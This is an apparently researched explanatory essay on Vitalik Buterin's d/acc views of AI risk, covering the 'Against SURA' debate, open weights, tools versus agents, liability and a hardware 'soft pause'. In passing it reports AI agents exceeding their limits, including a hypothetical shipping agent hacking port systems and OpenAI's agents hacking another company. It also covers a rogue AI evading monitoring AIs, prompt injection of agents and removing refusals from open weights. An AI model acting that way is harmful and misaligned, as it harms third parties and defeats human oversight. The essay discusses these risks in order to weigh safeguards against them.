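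Governments also did some things very well. The US government's Operation Warp Speed paid companies to start making vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and Americans were getting them by December 2020. Covid is therefore poor evidence that central authorities usually do worse than everyone else. Buterin concludes only that a decentralized approach would deal better with risks "from the center itself." That is almost true by definition, and it doesn't show which approach is safer overall.

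### Nine polls and a failed board

In November 2023 Buterin asked his followers whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have, they would prefer that one group monopolize it or that everyone wait ten years. He posted versions of the question about advanced AI on three social media platforms, with three possible monopolists on each: a company, a government and an international body.

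A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. But each poll was small, and the nine results aren't independent evidence, because many of the same people may have answered several polls. The respondents also followed a founder of Ethereum, a system whose users often dislike central control, so a representative sample might have answered very differently.

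The question also left out the option of letting everyone have the technology at once, which many accelerationists would have chosen, and it assumed that a delay for everyone was possible. If the Internet Governance Project is right, somebody would need great power to enforce such a delay, so people who voted against a monopoly on AI might have ended up giving a single authority sole power to police it.

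The results surprised Buterin, and at first they worried him, because he feared that people were underestimating the harm a decade's delay would do. Later in the essay he used them as evidence that people don't trust any particular institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. The polls are modest evidence of that distrust, at least among his followers, but they don't show that it is justified.

Buterin also had a practical example in OpenAI's board, which the company had designed to let a few directors with no duty to investors put safety first. When they dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. The directors had formal control, but the company depended on its employees' skills and Microsoft's money.

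Someone who favors central control could reply that the board failed because it was too weak, and that a government agency backed by police wouldn't have given in. But the example is still a problem for any plan that relies on a company's promise to stop at the most dangerous moment. Its staff and investors would probably have the most to lose from stopping then, and they could try to replace whoever gave the order.

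### Alexander's case against SURA

The argument about a single leading laboratory became much more specific in the autumn of 2026, when Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander defines SURA as the view that companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing. Under this view, employees should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect other countries to continue. Alexander's main complaint is that the people who demand all this have no plan for what happens if the race goes on without them.

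He prefers Plan A, a global pause, but doesn't expect to get it. Without a pause, the world will be left with Plan C, and he thinks a large part of humanity's chance of survival depends on how well that goes. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify that nobody is cheating, while Plan C needs leading companies whose managers and staff understand the alignment problem. If everyone who understands the problem resigns, the race will continue without them.

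A calculation with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose Plan A has a 20% chance of happening and gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. Otherwise the world gets Plan C, which gives it 50%. The total chance of survival is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

Suppose a campaign for SURA raises the chance of Plan A to 25% but cuts Plan C's survival rate by a fifth, from 50% to 40%. The total survival rate drops to 52.5%, and Alexander is right to oppose the campaign. If Plan C's survival rate had started at only 10%, the same campaign would raise the total from 26% to 28.5%. People therefore have a good reason to support SURA if they think a company can't solve alignment in a race, and to oppose it if they think a company probably can.

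Mowshowitz considers Alexander's point about relying on Plan C his strongest, but doubts that SURA would hurt Plan C as much as Alexander fears and expects reasonable versions of SURA to help. Racing also uses up time that safety researchers need, and public resignations can alert people to the danger. Irving adds that Alexander admitted, far into his post, that he was attacking a weak version of the idea.

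### What if everyone followed Plan C?

Buterin found this disagreement painful because he has counted Alexander among his five greatest heroes since his teens. Under Plan C, as Buterin summarizes it in his 28 November essay, the safety-minded companies would agree among themselves on the final pause, unless only one of them was left, and would release their AI just before the other companies caught up.

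Buterin compares Alexander's plan to a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted his own side to dominate. Alexander's tone is much wiser, but Buterin thinks the two plans are almost the same, because both conclude that the good guys should build powerful AI first.

His main argument uses Alexander's own earlier work, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which distinguishes symmetric weapons from asymmetric ones. Violence is symmetric, because a bad person's punch hurts as much as a good person's. Logical debate is asymmetric, because under good conditions sound arguments are easier to find for true claims than for false ones. If you use symmetric weapons, you will win only by luck. A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon, since it gives the same power to whoever has it. Plan C would therefore work just as well for a company that was sincerely wrong about what is good.

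Alexander's asymmetric weapons favor people who are right, which is close to d/acc's preference for defense but not identical to it. D/acc's tools favor people who want to be left alone. An air filter, for example, is more useful for protecting people than for harming them, but it protects bad people as well as good ones. Buterin moves easily between the two ideas because he thinks both sides in an ordinary conflict may have good reasons to believe they are right, so protecting both is safer than helping one win.

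He illustrates this with a Chinese podcast about the "block size war", in which Bitcoin's supporters fought from about 2015 to 2017 over whether to use larger blocks so that the system could process more transactions at once. The presenter calls it a tragedy in which two good ideals collide and one must die. Both survived in a way, though, because supporters of larger blocks copied the software and started a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. Under Plan C, people who disagreed with the winning company might have no comparable way to leave.

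Buterin also asks us to judge a plan by what would happen if everyone followed it. If three companies all consider themselves the responsible one, each will try to widen its lead and will see the other two as a threat. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin expects this to end in confrontation and an arms race. A plan for one company to lead also depends on guesses about whether alignment is possible, whether safety promises would survive competition, and whether rivals would cooperate after one company had pulled ahead.

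EconoTimes describes a harsher Plan C than Buterin's summary does. In its version, which is closer to a pivotal act, the leading company would halt its rivals around the world and then share the gains. Buterin doubts the promise to share, because a national program might mainly benefit citizens of the company's own country and leave most people elsewhere with no legally enforceable claim.

He blames this on a change in San Francisco Bay Area culture. He thinks AI thinkers there used to want rules that a large coalition could accept, and now mostly discuss which small coalition should win. This may be true of some of them, but it explains Alexander's view without refuting it. Alexander could believe in large coalitions and still think that none will form in time.

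### Is it like Ukraine, or like a second militia?

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces part of Alexander's reply on X. Alexander says his first choice is a pause among governments and his second is a pause among the safest companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he doesn't think the next step after failing to reach a fair bargain should be to press the better side to surrender.

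As comparisons, he says he wouldn't ask soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also dislikes Twitter and both American political parties, but he still uses Twitter and supports the Democrats as the lesser evil.

Pace replies with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another, a new social-media site is so addictive that it kills its users, and a rival builds an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe after everyone has joined.

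The real disagreement is about two differences between the sets of examples. The first is whether what is being built is deadly no matter who builds it. Ukraine's army isn't likely to kill all Ukrainians by accident, but a company that follows Plan C might kill everyone, including its own staff. Pace is more convincing here, at least to people who think superintelligence is that dangerous, as Alexander and his critics mostly do.

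The second point is whether anyone can stop both sides. Pace's Mexican government can arrest both militias. In Alexander's examples of war and nuclear weapons, no such authority exists, so the worse side wins if the better side stops. Alexander's argument is therefore stronger as long as no government is willing to restrain all the companies. Buterin also faces a difficulty here, because the most obvious way out of the race is a strong authority above the companies, and he distrusts that too.

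Decker agrees with Alexander but imagines a less dramatic danger. He expects a rogue AI to behave like a cancer, evading the other AIs that monitor it long enough to cause a disaster, for example with a biological weapon. He argues that a company with a lead can afford closer monitoring, which is a reason to want some companies to be profitable and ahead. It is a much weaker reason to want one company to have a decisive lead, because a dozen well-funded companies could monitor their own systems and each other's.

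### One attacker may be enough

The best argument for central control is that even a fairly bad authority could be better than none if one person with an open-weights model could cause a catastrophe. This argument doesn't depend on trusting the people in charge.

As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons with glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have controlled those materials as they control uranium. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 800 such people among today's eight billion, and police who caught 99% of them would still miss eight.

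Open weights could create the same situation for biological or digital weapons. A company that runs a closed model can refuse a request, notice a suspicious customer and close the account. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can run the model themselves and remove the refusals.

Buterin proposes making attacks fail, using the clean air, fast vaccines and secure software that d/acc promotes. These defenses work against every attacker, including a government, whereas a surveillance system works only against people its owner wants to catch. They would also remain useful if somebody stole a closed model.

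Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, adds that access to powerful AI helps defenders protect their own systems. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he calls concentrated power the greatest risk. He thinks several competing companies with closed models are already much safer than one, and that open weights are safer still. An open letter that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog similarly warns that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", and that outsiders might not be able to tell when one had gone wrong.

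The letter also supports distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. American companies often accuse Chinese laboratories of using it to copy their work. Buterin has trouble taking the term "distillation attackers" seriously and feels some sympathy for the accused laboratories. He thinks that if AI turns out to be about as important as the industrial revolution, it is natural to want all of humanity to share it, and not to let a small group in one country decide who will be a second-class citizen.

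More access helps defenders only if they can use it in time. An attacker needs to find only one hospital with old software, so defenders have to fix all of them. Suppose 800 people a year try to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 8% a year, and about 98% over fifty years. If better defenses made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the fifty-year figure would fall to 33%. That is a large improvement but still not safe, so the defenses would have to keep getting better.

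Central control has the same problem. If a world authority prevented every attack but had a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance of tyranny over fifty years would be about 39%. All these numbers are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the comparison. A monopoly could also fail to prevent attacks if its staff misused the technology or someone stole it.

Buterin leaves the question open. In the last part of his November essay, he considers how he would approach AI safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more worried about open weights. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) mentions "split model weights" among his suggestions. This presumably means dividing a model's parameters among several holders so that none could run it alone. If running the model required any three of five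 holders, for example, two thieves or two corrupt governments couldn't use it by themselves. Control over the model would still be centralized, but no single person or government would hold it.

Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that one AI model alone could pose a serious risk of extinction. Bostrom similarly thinks the case for worldwide surveillance is only about as strong as the probability that the world is vulnerable in the way he describes. If there is an attack that no filter, vaccine or software patch could stop, better defense won't be enough, and somebody would have to prevent people from attempting it.

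## What future with superintelligence does it want instead?

Many people who distrust a single authority would rather have many companies and people develop AIs of similar strength, so that no AI could dominate the others even after they all became superintelligent. In the 2023 essay, Buterin calls this plan polytheistic AI. He finds it interesting but doubts that the balance would last, and he wouldn't be satisfied if it did. He would rather see people gradually merge with their machines.

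### A balance that needs constant work

Buterin's doubts come partly from Ethereum. Several independent teams write clients, the programs computers run to take part in the network. The people who run them put up coins as a stake, and a new part of the record becomes final once computers representing two thirds of the stake agree on it. At one time more than 70% of the network used one client, Prysm. A serious bug in Prysm could have made a false record final even if every other client had rejected it.

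Ethereum's developers and users pressed people to switch from Prysm to other clients, and in late 2023 Buterin reported that Prysm's share was under 45%. A bug in Prysm could still have delayed agreement, because the other clients together accounted for less than two thirds of the stake, but it could no longer have made a false record final by itself. Buterin compares such efforts to an old libertarian dream in which social pressure, rather than government, breaks up monopolies. He says they worked "to some extent", but stresses that the market didn't produce this result automatically.

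This is good evidence that competition alone may not spread power, because the conditions for spreading it were so favorable. Clients are free, switching is fairly easy, and many Ethereum users care about decentralization. An AI company that sent a third of its customers to its rivals would lose a lot of money. But Prysm's decline shows that people can restore a balance if they try, so the Ethereum example doesn't show that a balance among AIs must collapse.

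Self-improvement could make such a balance much harder to restore. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative strength stays the same, but if they grow faster than exponentially, a small lead gets bigger. Suppose A starts 10% ahead of B, and each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its ability, because a more capable AI is better at improving itself. By the time B has doubled its ability, A is 22% ahead. By the time B's ability has grown tenfold, A is eleven times as capable as B. One big discovery, such as a way to multiply computing power by 100, could have a similar effect almost at once.

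The example shows how a balance could collapse, but not how likely that is, because nobody knows whether AI will grow like this. A's ability would soon become infinite in the example, so in reality a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would have to slow it down at some point. Rivals can also catch up by copying the leader, for instance through distillation.

Even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs would leave the important decisions to machines, so Buterin's worry that people will become pets applies to a hundred such AIs as much as to one.

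### Tools instead of agents

Buterin's alternative starts with what developers build today. In 2025 he wrote that they should build "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of "new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life." A mecha, in Japanese comics and films, is a giant robot that makes the human pilot inside much stronger but lets the pilot decide where to go. An AI tool similarly responds to the person using it, while an agent pursues a goal through many steps by itself.

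In 2023, Buterin used drawing as his everyday example. The best-known image generators made a whole picture from one instruction. He preferred the AI features in Photoshop, which let an artist and an AI take turns improving the same picture. He tried them and thought they worked quite well once he got used to them.

For bigger jobs he mentions the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI "mind" into separate parts and have people give feedback between them. Suppose a city wants less traffic. One system could interpret the traffic data and another could propose several plans. Residents would choose a plan before a third system changed any traffic lights. If a single agent did everything, people might learn only afterward that it had reduced congestion by closing the road to the hospital.

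Buterin thinks this approach could also make AI safer. If people give feedback at every step, they have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, so it is less likely to do something completely contrary to human values. He also argues that AI used as a mecha suit wouldn't cause a catastrophe unless its user wanted one. He relies on d/acc's defenses to protect against users who do.

Tools and agents differ in degree. An assistant that shows you each email before sending it is close to being a tool, while one that answers all your email during a month's vacation is much more like an agent. Buterin calls this difference "feedback distance". On 19 February 2026 he told Sigil, the pseudonymous developer of an AI agent, that increasing this distance was bad for the world. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he complained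 that for now it meant producing "slop" instead of solving people's problems.

### From tools to a shared mind

Buterin expects somebody to build a superintelligence eventually, so he doesn't think tools will be enough forever. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as people do, people "using tools with their hands" won't be able to compete, and he therefore wants to bring people and machines closer together.

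The next technologies on Buterin's 2025 list are virtual reality, myoelectrics and brain-computer interfaces. Myoelectric devices read the electrical signals in muscles, so a wristband can detect that you are about to move a finger. A brain-computer interface exchanges signals with the brain directly. Buterin expects it to cut the time a person and a computer need to respond to each other from seconds to milliseconds. He also expects people to find it less tiring to have a computer look up facts or carry out a plan. The interface might also let people share their thoughts in more detail than words allow.

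For an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as you, waiting five seconds while you type is like a person waiting 83 minutes. An interface that cut the delay to five milliseconds would reduce that to five seconds. But it would speed up only the communication, so if you needed half a second to decide, the AI would still wait the equivalent of about eight minutes.

Buterin also considers changing the mind itself, because faster interfaces would not be enough. People might improve their brains through biology and eventually upload their minds to computers, which might run them much faster. He calls uploading the ultimate d/acc for physical security, because people could make backups of themselves instead of protecting "squishy human bodies." In the final stage, the superintelligence would be partly human.

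Buterin admits that the later stages "get weird". He takes seriously the worries that people may be unable to reverse the changes, that the powerful might get them first, and that it would be terrible if someone hacked a device that can write to your brain. He would therefore like a security-focused open-source movement to take a leading role. In January 2025 he conceded that the leading projects in brain interfaces, wrist sensors and eye tracking were still proprietary. One of his more hopeful examples was Openwater, whose low-cost imaging tools could be useful in medicine and brain interfaces.

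Buterin answers the worry about inequality by arguing that independent superintelligent AIs would make inequality worse, and that people who can use ChatGPT already have an advantage over those who can't. The second point is weaker, because someone without ChatGPT can start using it later and stop at any time, while a person who doesn't want brain surgery might have to choose between having it and losing a job to someone who has had it.

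He also thinks this path could be more popular than a pause, because it gives developers something profitable to build. People would first have to stop assuming that technology is dangerous if it touches the human body and safe if it stays separate. He has polls on delay but none on merging. Many people would enjoy a better drawing tool and still refuse an implant, so support for the early steps may not extend to the later ones.

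### What developers could build in 2026

On 9 February 2026, Buterin published a post about nearer-term work. He thought that "working on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) was a mistaken goal by itself because it doesn't specify what kind of AI future people want. ForkLog reports that one of the four areas of work he proposed was better tools for using AI privately.

The simplest way to keep your questions to an AI private is to run the model on your own computer, so that they never leave it. But the strongest models usually need much bigger machines, and a company that runs one for you can use your payments to link your questions together. Zero-knowledge proofs could prevent this. You could pay a deposit once, and each request would then include a proof that the sender had enough credit, without revealing who they were. What you write might still identify you, for example if you ask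 about your own medical history.

Buterin also wants people to be able to check AI services, and Coinspeaker mentions his idea of using cryptography to verify how a model behaves. For example, a company might prove that it had used the model you paid for and not a cheaper one, though the proof wouldn't show that the answer was correct.

All of this gives users more control over their AI, but it doesn't ensure that the AI stays a tool, because people can also run an autonomous agent on their own computer. The same post even looked forward to AI agents that pay each other, put down security deposits and settle disputes on Ethereum. Five days earlier, Ethereum's official account had promoted ERC-8004, a standard for how agents find and review each other, pay for jobs and check the results.

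By October Buterin expected agents to become even more important. In a talk in Singapore, transcribed in FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), he said people might soon ask an agent to write and run programs for them instead of using an app. Apps might even disappear as agents began to deal with each other directly. He warned that an agent could misunderstand its user or fall for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

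Preferring tools is in some tension with building a marketplace for agents. Buterin could reply that people will use agents in any case, and that a public market gives any one company less power than a private system would. A deposit could also help, since an owner who would lose $1,000 if an agent cheated on a $100 job has good reason to supervise it. But whenever one agent hires another, the person who wanted the job done is one step further from the result. Ten days after the post, Buterin criticized this kind of increase in feedback distance.

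### Would people slow the machines down?

A partnership between people and machines is hard to sustain if the machines do better alone. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay of its author's personal views, describes a hypothetical company that can do almost everything without human labor, including research, negotiation and manufacturing. If it outperforms rivals whose staff use AI, and people only slow the work down, human managers and owners will have a powerful incentive to step aside.

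Suppose a project involves 100 hours of human work, including one hour of decisions that people want to keep for themselves. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 10.9 hours when people make those decisions and 10 hours when AI makes them. Many companies would accept that delay. If AI works a thousand times as fast, the project takes about 66 minutes when people make the decisions and 6 minutes when AI does.

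Something like this has already happened in chess. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers of their own. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely adds much.

Buterin can't easily dismiss this objection, because he made much the same argument against *Star Trek*. He proposes making the connection so close that people no longer hold the machine back. Neither essay shows that this would work. If the machine did nearly all of a merged mind's thinking, the machine might still be faster without the human part. Wiblin, introducing the 80,000 Hours interview, said he suspected that merging with AI was a "vain hope."

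People may be able to keep control more easily where speed matters less. A jury, for example, can take an extra day because no rival court will replace it for being slow. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz would prefer a human jury that can ask AIs questions and deliberately overrule them to a jury of AIs, because juries exist partly to prevent abuses by the legal system.

Narayanan is also more hopeful about ordinary work. In a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he predicted that AI would greatly amplify what people can do, and ended with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". This is close to the first stage of Buterin's plan and doesn't require an implant. But Narayanan made an exception for a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement, the case that worries Buterin most.

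Another problem is that brain implants develop more slowly than AI. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that an implant had let a woman with ALS, who could no longer speak clearly, communicate at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation. This was a great achievement, but still very far from a shared mind. Implants require surgery and years of trials, while software companies can release a better model every few months. Buterin describes progress from chatbots in 2024 to "proving the Riemann Hypothesis", a famous problem in mathematics, in 2026.

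Buterin expects AI to help with research on brain interfaces, which might narrow the gap. He wrote in 2025 that superintelligence could be five years away or fifty. Fifty years might be enough for his plan, but five almost certainly wouldn't be, so if superintelligence is close, the plan depends on somebody slowing AI down first.

Buterin had wanted developers to build tools instead of highly autonomous agents, but companies are releasing agents anyway. By October 2026 Anthropic was introducing Claude Duet, which Mowshowitz described as its answer to other "proactive" agents such as Muse and Dot. Buterin's criticism of Sigil gives a company little reason to withdraw a product that sells, though liability for harm, which he also supports, might give it one.

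Some people inside the AI companies see no alternative to AI ruling people permanently after superintelligence. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes one of them, a man who is building AI at a big laboratory. He didn't want this outcome, but he feared extinction more. Teslo found that such views weren't unusual in San Francisco, though she had lived there for only three weeks.

Others still hope to keep people in charge without merging with AI. Mowshowitz describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI to monitor and control other AIs, so that the trustworthy ones stay ahead and the rest never become powerful enough to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

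## What changed between the 2023 essay and the 2025 essay?

Buterin thought the most compelling criticism of the 2023 essay was that there might not be enough time for its approach to work. Merging people with machines would probably take decades, and even fitting air filters everywhere would take years. The critics, who came from the AI safety community, agreed that people could concentrate on good technologies if strong AI were fifty years away. But they thought AI might match humans within three years and become superintelligent three years after that. In that case, governments would also have to slow down the bad technologies, with rules that might upset powerful people.

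If builders fitted good filters in 5% of a country's buildings each year, they would finish in 20 years, but 70% of the buildings would still have none after six years.

In 2025, Buterin conceded that his 2023 essay had offered no specific strategy for slowing dangerous technology, only "vague appeals" not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. He had wondered whether a ban might be popular but hadn't proposed one. He now considered what regulation he would support if AI were very dangerous and superintelligence might be five years away. He chose legal liability, and a temporary cut in the world's computing power if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough. He designed both with the weaknesses of SB-1047 and the problem of military exemptions in mind.

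### Who should pay for the damage?

Liability lets victims sue whoever is responsible for the harm. Legislators don't have to decide in advance which models are dangerous, so a new way of training AI doesn't make the rule obsolete. Buterin notes that libertarian-leaning economists often support liability for this reason.

For example, a shipping company might tell an AI agent to reduce delays. One company developed the model, and another offers it as an online service. The agent hacks into a port's computers to move the shipping company's vessels up the queue, and two tankers collide. The victims could sue the user (the shipping company), the deployer (the company offering the service), the developer or the port.

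Buterin thinks holding users liable creates the best incentives, because users decide what to do with the AI. A shipping company, for example, would want an assistant that asks before doing anything drastic, so developers would have a reason to build tools instead of independent agents. Developers would also have less reason to protect themselves by keeping models closed, checking every customer's identity or refusing to serve whole regions.

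But many users couldn't pay for the damage a catastrophe would cause, which weakens their incentive to be careful. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $2.5 million of damage on average, so a company that could pay for all the damage should buy it. A company worth $50 million can't lose more than that. The safeguard would save it only $250,000 on average, so it would do better financially to take the risk.

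Buterin thinks people exaggerate this problem, because an AI developer's average customer has money to lose and would demand a safer product. Still, he accepts that liability has to fall on someone with enough money to take care, so he would consider extending it to deployers and developers. Deployers would then have a reason to monitor their customers, and developers to test a model before releasing it.

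Neither has much control over open weights. Buterin replies that the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway, and that people who want an open model to do something its developer disallowed usually have to retrain it first. He compares this kind of liability to a tax on control. A company could release something it doesn't control, or keep control and use perhaps 20% of that control for the public's purposes. However, a company might publish a dangerous model just to avoid the tax.

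Buterin's most unusual idea is to also make the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A port whose computers were hijacked this way would have to pay. This may seem unfair, since the port is also a victim, but it would give the port a strong reason to secure its computers before an attack. Its insurer might inspect them and charge more if they were out of date. The rule would be harder to defend for a small clinic that can't afford new machines, or when no reasonable precaution would have stopped the AI.

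Buterin wants this rule to encourage better security everywhere, especially in computing and biology. He also cites Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a way to encourage info defense. But he warns against imposing liability everywhere, because people with little money need to be able to try new things without fear of lawsuits.

The main objection to liability is that it works only if a court survives the disaster and can make somebody pay. Buterin concedes that liability doesn't solve the problem of armies, which are often above the law. It is also a weak deterrent against extinction, because a company can't lose more than everything it owns. A lawsuit is therefore no greater a threat to a company that might destroy the world than to one that might destroy a city.

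Liability is better suited to smaller disasters. When OpenAI's agents hacked into another company in 2026, OpenAI was the user, deployer and developer at once, and it had plenty of money. The prospect of paying for all the damage would have given it a good reason to test its agents more carefully.

### A switch for the world's AI chips

If Buterin became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability, he would support a soft pause. Governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, and use it only at a critical moment.

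Manufacturers would put a small security chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in laptops or phones. The hardware would stop running unless the chip received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

The pause would be all or nothing because the signatures wouldn't be tied to any particular device. In effect, the three bodies would sign the message "AI hardware may run this week", and every chip in the world would accept it. Anyone who received the message could pass it on. The bodies therefore couldn't let an American data center run without also letting a Chinese one run, and they couldn't exempt an army that used the same hardware.

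The signers might still try to sign the message secretly and give it only to a friendly government. To prevent this, Buterin suggests having the chip also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures appeared on a public blockchain.

Buterin aims for a 90–99% cut in available computing power instead of 100% so that nobody has to put spy chips in people's laptops or force draconian measures on small countries. He also expects the weekly signatures needed to keep AI hardware running to be annoying enough that people would resist extending the system to their own computers.

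Buterin argues that this limit would remain useful as technology changed, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power for several generations. Cutting that power by a factor of 10 to 100 might determine whether people could stop a runaway AI. Better algorithms would gradually offset the cut. If their efficiency tripled every year, they would offset a tenfold cut in about two years and a hundredfold cut in about four. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

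Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause "temporary stopgaps". He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now, and the soft pause deliberately exempts laptops. Five years is a rough guess. If a data center is 100,000 times as powerful as a laptop, chips and algorithms together would have to improve tenfold every year for a laptop to match it in five years. If they improved fourfold a year, it would take about eight years.

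He wants to use the time to build the defenses that d/acc promotes, and he claims that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The Covid vaccines are a good example of wartime work, but they suggest a smaller ratio, since scientists developed them in less than a year and earlier vaccines had often taken about ten.

### Would governments agree to it?

One critic told Buterin that the soft pause was naive without military enforcement, and that such enforcement clearly wouldn't happen. According to Coinlive, a crypto news site, Buterin replied that the task was daunting but less difficult than other kinds of pause, because the hardware would enforce it. Governments would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. A country that wanted to cheat later would have to spend months preparing to manufacture new hardware, instead of secretly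 flipping a few switches.

This is a good answer to cheating once the chips are in place, but it doesn't explain why governments would agree to install them. A government might also order a separate batch without the security chip for its army. Buterin proposes random inspections, which would have to include military sites. In the same essay he worries that powerful countries and companies are becoming less cooperative and more openly selfish, which makes such an agreement less likely. By October 2026 the United States and China had both refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

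Short timelines are also a problem for the soft pause. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year and every new industrial machine contains the security chip. After two years, older machines would still provide 11% of the power. Governments would have to wait slightly longer before they could cut computing power by 90%, and more than four years before they could cut it by 99%. If superintelligence is five years away, they would have to agree almost immediately.

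Although Buterin distrusts central control, he would give three organizations a switch for most of the world's AI. He defends this by arguing that the switch would treat everyone equally. He contrasts it with American export controls on chips, which are based on the assumption that one side is trustworthy and the other isn't, and with Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the race and then limit China. The three organizations couldn't use the switch to help a favorite, but any of them could threaten to stop everyone's hardware unless it got something it wanted.

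The organizations could also stop it by accident. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown within a year would be about 14%. They could prevent most of these shutdowns by signing several weeks in advance, but then a deliberate pause would take several weeks to begin.

Buterin says that merely having the switch would do developers little harm. Using it would be far more disruptive, because data centers train new models and also run the AI that people already use. A hospital that relied on AI to read X-rays might lose it overnight, so governments might hesitate to use the switch even when they should.

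Nautilus describes a later proposal that avoids this problem. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including some from Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford, suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train the most advanced models. For perhaps ten years, they would make chips that could run existing models but not efficiently train new ones. The hospital could then keep using its AI. But these chips would also let a dangerous model that was already running continue, while Buterin's switch would shut down most of the hardware it needed.

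### Did Buterin keep the soft pause?

Buterin kept the soft pause in his later statements, although he became more willing to slow AI in other ways. In July 2025 he replied to *AI 2027* in an essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin wrote that slowing superintelligence down was still good, and that a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive and most robust way to do it. He insisted that armies must not be exempt. He also thought that many techniques for protecting hardware from hackers could help inspectors verify a treaty.

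By February 2026 he was open to what he called "anti-data-center populism", Coinlive reports. He thought opposition to data centers in crowded areas wouldn't delay advanced AI much by itself but could be a first step toward limits on industrial hardware. He estimated that such limits could leave the world with 10 to 100 times less computing power if chips stayed as they were, and 100 to 10,000 times less than in a future where chips kept improving.

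When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to new AI data centers, Buterin said in March that his own plan, having the ability to cut computing power by 90–99%, would be better (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*).

He also proposed conditions for starting a temporary halt. Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, an Israeli news report, lists a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, and signs that people were losing control of AI. Otherwise, development would continue as usual. The 2025 essay had mentioned warning signs but hadn't set such conditions. A rise in unemployment would be fairly easy to measure, but companies and governments could argue for months about whether people were losing control of AI.

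In November 2026 Buterin went further and supported slowing the growth of computing power immediately, instead of waiting for an emergency. According to Coinspeaker's Daniel Frances, Buterin also argued that even if this proved to be a mistake, it would be no worse than at least ten other political mistakes.

Some people in the AI safety community proposed longer delays. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power among more companies and countries. In an interview that month, Kokotajlo discussed how the United States and China might agree to it (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). So he and Buterin both wanted to slow AI down without letting one company control it.

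### From surviving to thriving

The 2025 essay also addressed a weakness in the original map, which showed how technology could protect people but covered little of what they might do once they were safe. Buterin had described a hopeful future with AI elsewhere in the 2023 essay, but he later thought it felt disconnected from the argument for d/acc.

He therefore added the survive-thrive axis to the map. It runs from technologies that keep people alive to technologies that improve their lives. He argues that the two kinds often depend on the same science.

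Solar panels and batteries are Buterin's clearest example. They can keep a village's lights on when the power grid fails and provide cheap, clean energy for economic growth. Zero-knowledge proofs and similar tools protect patients' privacy, which may make them more willing to share medical data with researchers. He also mentions research on whether viruses that remain in the body contribute to Long Covid. There are some signs that they contribute to Alzheimer's too, and he suggests that if they do, dealing with them might be important for curing aging. This is much more speculative than the solar example.

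The new axis makes d/acc easier to pay for in some cases. A family may buy solar panels to save money and also get protection from power cuts, so nobody has to persuade them to prepare for a disaster. But it also makes it harder to say what d/acc excludes. Almost any useful invention improves somebody's life, so being near the "thrive" end isn't enough reason to prioritize a technology.

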